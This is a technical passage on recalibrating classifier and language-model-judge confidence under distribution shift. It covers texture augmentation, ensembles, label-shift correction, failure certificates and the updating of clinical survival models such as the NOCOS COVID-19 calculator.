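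In the worked example, adding pictures of textures such as gravel to the data used to fit the temperature reduces the model's overconfidence on the target. The two-class model has a confidence of 0.85 on the 600 labeled source images and is right on 85% of them. It also has a confidence of 0.85 on the 60 added textures, each of which counts as half right. The temperature must therefore match an average accuracy of (510 + 30)/660, or about 0.82, so the fit lowers every confidence by about three points. On the target, where accuracy is 0.75, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from ten points to seven. The model is now three points underconfident on the source, where it had been calibrated.

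The textures contain no information about the target domain, and using them lowers the network's confidence whether or not the data shift. This helps because networks are usually overconfident after a shift. If accuracy had risen in the new domain, the same correction would have made calibration worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that lower calibration error on the target domain tended to go with higher calibration error on the source domain. This held on Living17, Entity30, the eye photographs, the tissue slides and the chest X-rays, and the pattern was most striking for the methods with textures. A hospital that keeps its old scanner running next to the new one would therefore tend to get worse-calibrated predictions on images from the old one, unless it used a separate temperature for each scanner.

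The number of textures also matters. With 600 textures in the example instead of 60, the fitted confidence would be about 0.68, and the model would be underconfident even on the target. The study tried amounts from 2% to 100% of the calibration set, and the best amount differed between datasets. In its plots for the tissue slides, source error reaches about 0.4. For most methods and datasets, 10% was a reasonable compromise, but an owner without target labels can't tell whether it is the right amount for a particular shift.

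Choices made during training gave a similar benefit. Without recalibration, networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which discourage extreme probabilities, had the lowest target calibration error on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their error was half that of standard training. After recalibration, the training losses no longer differed consistently, so someone who cannot retrain a network loses little if they recalibrate it. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration map used, and textures improved their calibration too.

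### The reversal in ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three from the networks they had already trained, and with every calibration strategy these were better calibrated under shift than single models. But with ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse. On the eye photographs, the mammograms and the tissue slides, they raised calibration error on the target and raised it even more on the source.

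Averaging already lowers confidence when the ensemble's members disagree, which probably explains the reversal. If two members give "dog" a probability of 0.85 and the third gives it 0.30, the average is 0.67. Members disagree more on unfamiliar images, so averaging lowers confidence more on those images, where more caution is warranted. Lowering each member's confidence before averaging corrects the same problem twice and leaves the ensemble underconfident.

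The order of the steps also mattered. Temperature scaling each member before averaging gave lower error on the target, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature tended to give lower error on the source. A temperature fitted last, on source labels, restores the confidence that averaging removed, which is right only while the images still come from the source. For ensembles, they recommend scaling each member on ordinary source labels, averaging the results, and leaving out the textures.

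## Language-model judges moved between tasks with sixteen labels

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. Some judges output a probability with each grade, such as 0.8 that an answer is correct, and a team can use these probabilities to decide which answers to release and which to send to a person. Teams also reuse judges on new tasks, such as grading chat summaries after school mathematics, and the probabilities may then no longer match the share of correct answers. The team can carry over a recalibration map from the old task, or it can fit a new one to a small set of labels, since somebody who knows the new task can often check 16 answers in an afternoon.

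In the preprint *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared these options for 13 judges and eight tasks. The tasks are mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, chat summaries, short programs, and questions that invite false answers. Two small language models each answered 40 questions per task. A judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and rated how correct the model's answer was with a number between 0 and 1.

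The 40 questions in each task were split into groups of 24 and 16. When a task was the source, the 24 labelled answers were used to fit the map. When it was the target, the 16 stood in for labels a team might collect and the 24 were kept for testing, so no map was tested on labels used to fit it.

Eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs of source and target. The eight main judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, produced 448 transfers on the first model's answers and another 448 on the second's. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model, added 56, for a total of 1,176.

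### Harm rates

The harm rate is the share of transfers in which recalibration worsens the judge's Brier score on the target. The table covers the first 448 transfers, and its last column gives the harm rate on the second model's answers. Each Brier score is the raw average of 0.414 plus the average change reported in the preprint.

| Method | Data used for the map | Brier score | Harm rate | Harm rate, second model |
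|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | None | 0.414 | – | – |
| Source Platt | 24 source labels | 0.362 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Source temperature | 24 source labels | 0.267 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Multi-domain temperature | 168 labels from the seven other tasks | 0.251 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Label-shift correction | 24 source labels, 16 unlabelled target scores | 0.437 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Target Platt | 16 target labels | 0.278 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
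| Target temperature | 16 target labels | 0.243 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The multi-domain method here fits a single temperature to pooled data and does not use the learned temperature predictor that Yu and colleagues tried on damaged photographs.

The preprint's abstract compares the harm rate of temperature scaling fitted on target labels (0.09) with that of Platt scaling fitted on source labels (0.34), so both the labels and the recalibration map differ. When Platt scaling is used for both, switching from source to target labels lowers the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. When temperature scaling is used for both, the rate falls only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the 95% intervals for those two rates overlap almost completely (0.02 to 0.26 and 0.00 to 0.24). For these small judges, choosing temperature scaling over Platt scaling mattered about as much as having target labels.

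There is also less evidence than the number of transfers suggests. A map fitted on target labels is the same whichever task is the source, so the 448 transfers contain only 64 distinct tests of it, one for each judge and task. A harm rate of 0.09 means that the map did harm in 6 of those 64 tests, each scored on 24 answers. Afrin and Shihab allow for this by resampling whole judges and tasks, which is why their intervals are so wide. They also repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the questions, and target temperature was best or tied for best every time.

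### Why a temperature does less damage

The intercept in Platt scaling carries the source task's accuracy (here, the share of answers that are correct) over to the target. If the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, the fitted slope is close to zero and the map gives every answer a probability close to the source accuracy. One in five Platt fits on source tasks had a slope below 0.01.

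If 90% of the source answers are correct but only 20% of the target answers are, a flat Platt map gives every target answer a probability of 0.90 and has a Brier score of 0.65 on the target. Temperature scaling has no intercept. When the judge is badly overconfident, the fit raises the temperature and pulls every score towards 0.50. A constant forecast of 0.50 has a Brier score of 0.25 at any accuracy, so temperature scaling can't do very badly on a new task, at least when it makes the scores less extreme.

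The best result in the table is modest by the same comparison. After temperature scaling on 16 target labels, the average Brier score is 0.243, hardly better than answering 0.50 every time. The raw scores were worse than that because they were extreme and often wrong. They also ranked the answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61, and recalibration can't fix the ranking.

The evidence for using target labels is stronger with the better judges. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Source Platt scaling raised it to 0.317 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while target Platt scaling lowered it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source Platt scaling raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284, while target Platt scaling lowered it to 0.180 and did no harm on any task. These target maps clearly beat the constant forecast. A source map can do more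 harm when a judge's raw probabilities are already decent, but one frontier model on eight tasks is weak evidence for a trend, and the model dates from September 2025.

The labels and scores also have problems. A small language model, rather than a fixed rule, decided the label for most of the chat summaries. The judges gave their confidence as a written number, and Gemma-2's was unreadable for 21% of answers, which were scored 0.5. Leaving those answers out changed the results very little. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised Gemma-2's failure rate to 59%.

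### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Afrin and Shihab prove that a team without labels from the new task can't guarantee calibration there unless it assumes something about the shift. This holds even if the team has labelled answers from the old task and unlimited unlabelled scores from the new one.

Let every case in the target look the same, with a single input and a single score. In world A, a quarter of these answers are correct. In world B, three quarters are. The source labels and the unlabelled target data are identical in both worlds, so any recalibration procedure must output the same probability $q$ in both. Its calibration error is $|q - \tfrac14|$ in world A and $|q - \tfrac34|$ in world B. These two errors add up to at least $\tfrac12$, so

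$$\max\left(\left|q-\tfrac14\right|,\ \left|q-\tfrac34\right|\right) \ge \tfrac14.$$

The best any procedure can do is output 0.50 and be wrong by a quarter in both worlds. The same argument applies to accuracies other than a quarter and three quarters. If the answers are never correct in one world and always correct in the other, it gives an error of at least one half.

Assuming a particular kind of shift rules out one of the worlds. Under covariate shift, if the source contains the same inputs, their source labels determine which world it is. A few target labels can identify the world without any assumption about the shift. For example, if 12 of 16 checked answers are correct, world A is very unlikely.

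### Estimating a new prevalence without labels

Label-shift correction needs the new prevalence, in this case the share of correct answers on the new task. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled scores with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM. Let $p_k$ be the model's probability for case $k$ and $\pi_S$ the source prevalence. Start with $\pi^{(0)} = \pi_S$ and repeat two steps:

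$$q_k^{(s)} = \frac{\frac{\pi^{(s)}}{\pi_S}\,p_k}{\frac{\pi^{(s)}}{\pi_S}\,p_k + \frac{1-\pi^{(s)}}{1-\pi_S}\,(1-p_k)}, \qquad \pi^{(s+1)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} q_k^{(s)}.$$

The first step applies the ordinary prevalence correction as if the current guess were right. The second step averages the corrected probabilities to get a new guess. The likelihood of the new data rises with each round until the estimates settle.

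Suppose a judge gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and is calibrated on a source task where half the answers are correct. It therefore gives 0.8 to 80% of correct answers and to 20% of wrong ones. On a new task, 680 of 1,000 answers get 0.8. The average score is 0.61, which replaces 0.50 as the estimated share of correct answers. Correcting the original scores for this new share gives 0.86 and 0.28, which average 0.68. Repeating the correction gives estimates of 0.72 and 0.74, and they eventually settle at 0.80, where the corrected scores are 0.94 and 0.50.

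An older method reaches the same figure by solving one equation. If the new prevalence is $\pi$, the share of answers with a score of 0.8 should be $0.8\pi + 0.2(1-\pi)$, and setting this equal to 0.68 gives $\pi = 0.80$. With real classifiers, the two methods can give different estimates. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal classes and tested it on samples of 1,000 cases. When the true prevalence was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the equation. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated the same change as in the example, from 50% to 80% positive cases. Recalibrating with estimated weights gave almost the same results as recalibrating with the true weights.

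All of this assumes label shift. The judge might instead have given 680 high scores because it gives them more readily to fluent summaries than to arithmetic, with half the answers still correct. EM would converge to 0.80 anyway. The correction would then raise average confidence from 0.61 to 0.80 while accuracy stayed at 0.50, nearly tripling the gap between them.

Saerens and colleagues recommend a likelihood-ratio test before any correction, because adjusting for a change that hasn't happened can lower accuracy. This is sensible, but a significant result shows only that a different prevalence would fit the new scores better. A more lenient judge would also produce one, even if the prevalence hadn't changed.

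On the real transfers between tasks, the label-shift correction was the only method that did worse than the raw scores on average. Afrin and Shihab applied it on top of the source Platt map, so it is fairer to compare it with that map alone. The correction raised the map's Brier score from 0.362 to 0.437. It also had only 16 unlabelled scores, while the smallest test sets that Saerens and colleagues tried held 100 cases.

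### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use the same assumption to estimate the calibration error on the target without labels, and then choose the temperature that makes the estimate smallest. Existing label-shift methods supply a weight $\omega$ for each class, the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency. For a bin $B$ of similar scores, the estimated share of positive cases on the target is

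$$\frac{\omega \times (\text{positive source cases in } B)/n}{(\text{target cases in } B)/m},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the total numbers of source and target cases.

In the judge example, $\omega$ is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. Correct answers with a score of 0.8 make up 40% of all source answers, and answers with that score make up 68% of the target. Their estimated accuracy is therefore 1.6 × 0.40/0.68 = 0.94, against a stated 0.8. For answers with a score of 0.2, it is 1.6 × 0.10/0.32 = 0.50. EM reached the same probabilities, so LaSCal would measure the error correctly.

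The method's temperature would not remove that error, because both scores need to go up, which requires an intercept. With squared gaps, the best temperature in this example is exactly 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. The estimator can be combined with other maps, but the standard method fits a temperature.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on image and review classifiers, using target data resampled so that all classes were equally common. The figures below are calibration errors summed over the classes, multiplied by 100, and averaged over four models. The EM column gives results for a version of EM that first recalibrates the classifier on source labels.

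| Data | Unchanged | Source temperature | EM | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal beats the source temperature throughout, but it clearly beats EM only on CIFAR-100 and the wildlife photographs. The CIFAR-100 result is suspicious because the fitted temperature was considerably higher than with related methods. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed this and suspect the optimisation is the cause. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability close to 1%. When the classes are equally common, a model that gives each exactly 1% has no class-wise calibration error but is useless. A Brier score would show whether the probabilities still carried any information.

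LaSCal, which Afrin and Shihab didn't run, also needs far more data than a team with a new judging task may have. On tissue slides, its error estimates were too high with 1,000 samples, and Popordanoska and colleagues give 4,000 as an example of a large enough number.

### Shifts built on purpose

A correction can fail on real tasks because its assumption is false or because the code estimates the weights badly. To tell these causes apart, Afrin and Shihab used the scores of the 12 openly available judges to build artificial shifts, so they knew the true shift in each case. Each fit used 200 source answers, and each test used 2,000 target answers. The table gives the average Brier score on the target.

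| Shift | Source Platt | Correction with estimated weights | Correction with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real transfers | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

They designed the strong covariate shift so that weighting had to matter. Answers with scores below the median were correct 75% of the time and those above it 25% of the time, and the source contained mostly high scores while the target contained mostly low ones. Platt scaling with a non-negative slope can't fit a falling curve, so its best fit is a constant. When fitted on the source, that constant is too low for the target. Weighting raises it, and the estimated weights worked as well as the true ones. Weighting therefore passed this control, but the resulting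 0.256 is still no better than always forecasting 0.50, so the control is only a check on the code.

Under mild covariate shift, weighting made no difference because the Platt map already fitted both populations well enough. Under label shift, EM recovered only about a third of the gain from using the true class frequencies, probably because the scores separate right from wrong answers poorly. If correct and incorrect answers get similar scores, a change in their proportions barely changes the distribution of scores, so EM has little information for estimating the new proportions. The conditional shift reversed the probabilities of correct and wrong answers at every score, so no method that relies on source labels could help.

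On real transfers, weighting had no effect. Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights with a classifier that used words and word pairs to distinguish source questions from target questions. In the median transfer, it separated them perfectly. Questions about arithmetic share few words with questions about Python functions, so no source question resembled the target more than the others did. The weights were therefore nearly equal, and after rescaling to an average of 1, they left the fit unchanged.

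The weights contained almost no information, yet their effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. In the image example, such a high value would have been a sign of well-behaved weights. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the source and target are known to overlap.

The perfect separation is weaker evidence of a lack of overlap than it seems, because Afrin and Shihab tested the classifier on the same texts they trained it on. With 40 short texts and many more word features than texts, a classifier can usually separate any two groups it was trained on, even two halves of the same task. Afrin and Shihab claim only that the texts don't overlap as measured by their words. Representing the questions another way, such as by difficulty, might reveal some overlap, but nobody has tested this on these transfers.

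### The accuracy gap as a warning

As a simpler check, some teams compare the share of correct answers on the old and new tasks, and distrust the old recalibration map if the two differ a lot. The check needs labels from the new task, which could be used to fit a new map instead.

The accuracy gap can be 0 even when the calibration error is large. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often and is calibrated on the source, so half of all answers are correct. On target A nothing changes, and the calibration error is 0. On target B, answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time, and answers scored 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Half of all answers are still correct, so the accuracy gap is 0 for both targets, but the calibration error on B is 0.50. If the two groups were instead correct 45% and 55% of the time, the higher score would still go to the group that is correct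 more often and the gap would still be 0, but the calibration error would be 0.20.

A large gap does tell the team something, because calibration error can never be smaller than the difference between accuracy and average confidence. Let $\pi$ be the accuracy and $\mu$ the average output of the map, on the source $s$ or the target $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_t \;\ge\; |\pi_t - \mu_t| \;\ge\; |\pi_t-\pi_s| - |\mu_t-\mu_s| - |\pi_s-\mu_s|.$$

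If the map's average output matched accuracy on the source task, and accuracy is 30 points lower on the target task while the average output is unchanged, the error on the target is at least 0.30. If the average output also falls by 30 points, this lower bound is 0.

In the experiments, the gap was a poor predictor of the effect of source Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 for the first model's answers, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 for the second's. The correlation would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if the gap had been computed with the same labels as the outcome, because the same sampling error would then have affected both. The Brier score of the raw scores on the 16 target labels predicted more reliably how well the recalibrated scores would do, for both sets of answers.

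### A certificate that needs thousands of labels

Afrin and Shihab also turn the bound into a certificate of failure, a statement that a borrowed map has a calibration error above some tolerance, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. They replace each average with its estimate and subtract a margin for sampling error:

$$L = |\hat\pi_t-\hat\pi_s| - |\hat\mu_t-\hat\mu_s| - |\hat\pi_s-\hat\mu_s| - 4\epsilon_s - 2\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(4(K+1)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

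Here $n$ is the number of labels from the task, $K$ is the number of candidate maps (six in the study) and $\delta$ is 0.05. If $L$ is above the tolerance, the team rejects the map. If $L$ is below it, the result is inconclusive, and the team can't treat the map as approved.

With 16 labels from each task, $\epsilon$ is 0.44 and the margin is 2.67. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so no result could trigger a rejection, and the certificate rejected nothing in 2,688 checks on the real data. With 1,024 labels from each task, the margin is still 0.33. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, the certificate detected 12.8% of the maps that exceeded the tolerance when it had 1,024 labels from each task. It detected none with 256 labels, and it never raised a false alarm.

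Part of this weakness comes from building the certificate around the accuracy gap. A team with labels and scores from the target can compare accuracy with average output there directly, using the first inequality above and no source labels. The margin is then $2\epsilon_t$, or 0.11 with 1,024 labels, and the estimate it is subtracted from is never smaller than the one in the certificate. The figure of 12.8% therefore understates what 1,024 labels could detect. With 16 labels, however, even the direct margin is 0.89, which is too wide to prove much, though 16 labels may still be enough to improve a map.

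### Better probabilities and worse decisions

Recalibrating a judge can improve its Brier score and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose 60% of the answers on a new task are correct and the judge gives every answer a score of 0.95. The team accepts any answer that scores at least 0.50 and sends the rest to a person. Accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and sending an answer to a person counts as a loss of 0.5. The team accepts every answer, so its average loss is 0.40. A Platt map fitted on harder tasks then lowers every score to 0.40. The Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.28, because 0.40 is closer to 0.60 than 0.95 is. But the team now sends every answer to a person, and its average loss rises to 0.50.

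Afrin and Shihab measured this effect with the same threshold and the same penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. For each judge and task, they fitted a Platt map on the seven other tasks. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An increase makes sense, but one this large is hard to reconcile with a penalty of 1 for a wrong acceptance. With 37% of answers accepted, the average can be at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685, even if every accepted answer is wrong. Afrin and Shihab must have used a larger penalty for a wrong acceptance or counted something else as well.

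The damage occurs when a map shifts the scores but the threshold stays fixed. A team that always accepts the top 74% of answers on a task would accept the same ones before and after any strictly increasing map. Temperature scaling, the method with the lowest harm rate, can't move a score across 0.50, so it would have changed no decision at that threshold.

### Other studies of language models

Several recent papers find the same problem with other kinds of confidence. *SCOPE* (2026) studies judges that pick the better of two answers and abstain when unsure, with a threshold meant to keep the error rate among their verdicts at or below 10%. When the threshold was set on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, error rates on harder benchmarks reached as much as 20%. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks and used on RewardBench gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%, within the limit, but the judge abstained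 more than it had to. The error rate also stayed within the limit when the threshold was moved between two benchmarks of similar difficulty.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) also found that the direction of transfer matters. They recalibrated the probabilities that models assign to their own words while solving mathematics problems. Maps fitted on a standard set of school problems helped on a harder version of it, but maps fitted on the harder set generally did harm on the standard one. If models are more overconfident on hard problems, a map fitted on them lowers confidence too much for easy ones. Isotonic regression was often effective with as few as 50 labels from the task itself. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports poor transfer between mathematics and factual questions in both directions,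 and offers a method that adapts the confidence on the new task.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest counterexample. They scored how confident a model's wording sounds, from "I believe" to "certainly", and fitted Platt maps to those scores. Moving the maps between three question-answering benchmarks improved calibration for every pair. The maps worked best when the models were miscalibrated in a similar way on both benchmarks. This fits the account of the intercept above, in which a borrowed shift helps if the new task needs a shift of about the same size. But three benchmarks give only six ordered pairs, and Afrin and Shihab's source Platt maps also improved calibration on average while harming it in a third of cases.

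Platt scaling sometimes works better than temperature scaling. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined the verdicts of many judges into one probability and recalibrated it on labels from the same benchmark. On RewardBench, the log loss was 0.022 with Platt scaling and 0.229 with a temperature, because the combined scores were off in one direction. So Platt scaling's intercept can help when the labels come from the task at hand, even though it does harm when the map is borrowed from another task. With only 16 target labels, the small judges still did better with a temperature, perhaps because a second parameter is hard to estimate from so few labels.

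Some researchers have tried to read confidence from a model's internal activations instead of using the confidence it states, hoping that this signal changes less between tasks. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that simple linear probes on a judge's activations generalise well to unseen benchmarks. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one domain, such as factual recall, and tested them on another, such as mathematics. The improvements were highly inconsistent across models and numbers of labels.

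Target labels don't always produce a usable threshold either. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds for when a model may answer, to keep risk within a limit. A threshold from one multiple-choice benchmark let the model answer 28.8% of the questions on another, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on the second benchmark itself. When a threshold was moved between two sets of open-ended questions, the model answered none, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between the sets. But a threshold set from target labels alone gave the same result, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Either there were too few target labels to support any threshold, or the model's confidence on those questions was too poor to meet the limit.

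## A Covid-19 survival model recalibrated through the pandemic

A hospital that uses a risk model eventually learns what happened to its patients, so it keeps collecting target labels, though each arrives weeks after the prediction. The model's maintainers must decide how often to update it, how many recent patients to use and how much of the model to re-estimate. Northwell Health, a hospital group in the New York City area, had to make these choices for its COVID-19 Survival Calculator (NOCOS). The calculator uses six measurements at admission, such as age and blood urea, to estimate a patient's chance of surviving 28 days.

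Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, fitted the model to 7,346 patients admitted to 11 of the group's hospitals between 2 March and 23 April 2020. They tested it on 1,889 patients from a twelfth hospital in the same weeks. Then they replayed the records of the 25,677 patients who came to the 12 hospitals up to April 2022, as if the calculator had been running throughout.

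They measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), which Austin and Steyerberg (2019) describe. It works like the binned calibration error but replaces the bins with a smooth curve $\hat g$, fitted to the outcomes, that gives the observed frequency at each predicted probability:

$$\mathrm{ICI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\hat g(p_i) - p_i\big|.$$

Deaths within 28 days fell from 23% among the early patients to 10.9% among the later ones. The calculator's AUROC changed little, from 0.772 at the twelfth hospital to 0.758 on the later patients, but its ICI rose from 0.047 to 0.119. That average error of 11.9 percentage points is close to the 12.1-point fall in mortality, so the calculator was mostly overestimating the risk of death, because its predictions still reflected the death rate of spring 2020. Treatments, vaccines and new variants had changed the risk for patients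 with the same measurements (conditional shift), although the mix of patients had changed too.

A correction that works for predicting deaths may not work for predicting another outcome. Fridgeirsson (2025) divided 4.2 million US Covid patients into fourteen quarterly cohorts. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the share who became critically ill fell from 33.1% to 10.7%, while the share who died rose from 1.8% to 4.9%.

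The overestimate also mattered for decisions. Levy and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts the deaths a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If staff flag every patient whose predicted risk of death is above $p_t$, and TP and FP are the numbers of flagged patients who die and survive,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}}{n} - \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{FP}}{n}.$$

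Net benefit is negative exactly when the death rate among flagged patients is below the threshold. Suppose a threshold of 20% flags 300 of 1,000 patients and 50 of them die. The net benefit is 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0125, so staff would do better to flag nobody. The unchanged calculator had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, even though it ranked patients almost as well as before. The updated calculator's net benefit was generally positive.

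### A window of 2,000 patients

Levy and colleagues checked the calculator on a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward by 500 patients, and checked again. Whenever the ICI in the window was above 0.03, they updated the model on those 2,000 patients. They didn't apply the new version until the 28-day follow-up was over, because a hospital would not know the outcomes sooner. When they removed this delay as an experiment, the results looked better than any hospital could have achieved.

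They tried four updates: changing the intercept, changing the intercept and slope, refitting the model with the same six predictors, and refitting it with a new choice of predictors. They tried the same updates on an ordinary logistic regression and on XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. For the logistic regression, they also tried a Bayesian method that adjusts the coefficients at every step, regardless of the ICI. The table gives the ICI over all the later patients.

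| Update | NOCOS | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Refit, same predictors | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Refit, new choice of predictors | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Bayesian | – | 0.024 | – |

For NOCOS, the updates lowered the ICI by 0.098 to 0.105. Updating the intercept alone lowered it by 0.098, as expected when the error is nearly the same for everyone. Levy and colleagues chose to update both the intercept and slope of NOCOS because this needs fewer patients than a refit and keeps the same predictors.

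The ICI misses part of the harm from refitting, because errors for individual patients can cancel out in a smoothed calibration curve. Some of that harm appears in how well the model ranks patients. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.762 without updates, 0.759 with a new intercept, 0.749 with a refit, and 0.736 with a new choice of predictors. Even a new intercept lowers the AUROC slightly, because patients from different months get different intercepts, which changes their order when the months are pooled. A Brier score would have reflected both calibration and ranking, but the study didn't use one.

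The gains also come partly from tuning, since Levy and colleagues chose the window length and the trigger by trying out values on patients from before 15 November 2021, who make up 18,407 of the 25,677 in the results. The omicron wave is a cleaner test because it began a month after the tuning data ended. In the supplement to Levy and colleagues (2022), the logistic regression had an ICI of 0.161 on omicron patients without updates and 0.019 with a new intercept and slope. Tuning two settings on earlier patients can't explain a gain of that size. The AUROC on omicron patients was 0.771 with or without the update, which suggests that the same intercept and slope lasted through the wave.

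### Intercept, slope or refit

Choosing among these updates involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. Updating only the intercept leaves some bias if, for example, age now matters less. A full refit can capture that change, but it also fits chance patterns in the latest 2,000 patients, which increases its variance.

For a logistic model there is a handy approximation. If an update estimates $k$ parameters from $n$ patients with an average event rate $\bar p$, its expected Brier score exceeds that of the true probabilities by about

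$$B^2 + \frac{k\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n},$$

where $B^2$ is the mean squared error that would remain with unlimited data. The square root of the second term is the typical error in a patient's predicted risk that comes from sampling alone. At the later patients' average death rate, a NOCOS window contains about 218 deaths, which gives the following figures.

| Update | Parameters | Typical sampling error | Deaths needed for an error of one point |
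|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | 0.7 points | 106 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 1.0 points | 212 |
| Refit of the logistic regression | 7 | 1.8 points | 742 |

The limit of one percentage point of error is arbitrary, and allowing two points would cut the number of deaths needed to a quarter. Still, the 212 deaths needed for the intercept and slope are close to the minimum of 200 events that Van Calster and colleagues cite for a calibration curve. A refit needs 742 deaths, which would take a window of about 6,800 patients.

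Fewer events should therefore favour recalibration. Levy and colleagues also built versions that predict survival to 7 days, when fewer patients have died. In the omicron wave, 4.1% of patients died within 7 days, or about 80 in a window. Over all the later patients, the 7-day NOCOS had an ICI of 0.023 after refitting and 0.017 after recalibrating the intercept and slope, according to the supplement. For the 7-day logistic regression, refitting gave a slightly lower ICI, 0.010 compared with 0.012, so the evidence from this comparison is mixed.

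### Sixty deaths a quarter

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, used much less data to predict death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted a model to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and then updated it through the 24 quarters from 2010 to 2015, when 13.2% of patients died.

Each quarter brought about 456 patients and 60 deaths. That gives 60 deaths per parameter for updating the intercept alone, 30 for updating the intercept and slope, and only 4 for a refit, which estimates 15 parameters. The table shows the results of updating the model every quarter using only the latest quarter's data.

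| Update | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Statistical tests choose the update | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Refitting lost all the gains from updating. The refitted models had a slope of 0.02, which means their predictions were far too extreme. There was almost no data to estimate some coefficients. In seven of the 24 quarters, for instance, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that the model uses as a predictor. By the approximation above, sampling error adds 0.0038 to the Brier score when the model is refitted and 0.0003 when only the intercept is updated, a difference of 0.0035. The actual difference was 0.005, which isn't surprising because the approximation underestimates the error when there are only four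 deaths per parameter.

The fourth row is a closed testing procedure, which uses a series of statistical tests to choose between leaving the model alone, updating the intercept, updating the intercept and slope, and refitting the model. It updated the model in 12 of the 24 quarters and chose a refit in five of them. With so few deaths, the tests can miss a real change, and when they find one, they may select an update that the data can't support. Later statistical alarms for lost calibration are limited by the same shortage of events.

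None of these updates made it a good model, since the AUROC was about 0.60 at best.

### How much old data to keep

A longer window includes more events, but the added ones are older. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to data from those years is calibrated to the middle of that period rather than to the present. They also note that researchers usually decide arbitrarily how much old data to keep.

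The same is true of NOCOS on a shorter timescale. A window of 2,000 patients took about 55 days to fill on average, so the typical patient in it had been admitted about four weeks before it closed. The 28-day wait for outcomes added another four weeks. A new map was therefore based on patients admitted about eight weeks before it came into use, and the delay would have been longer in a summer with few admissions.

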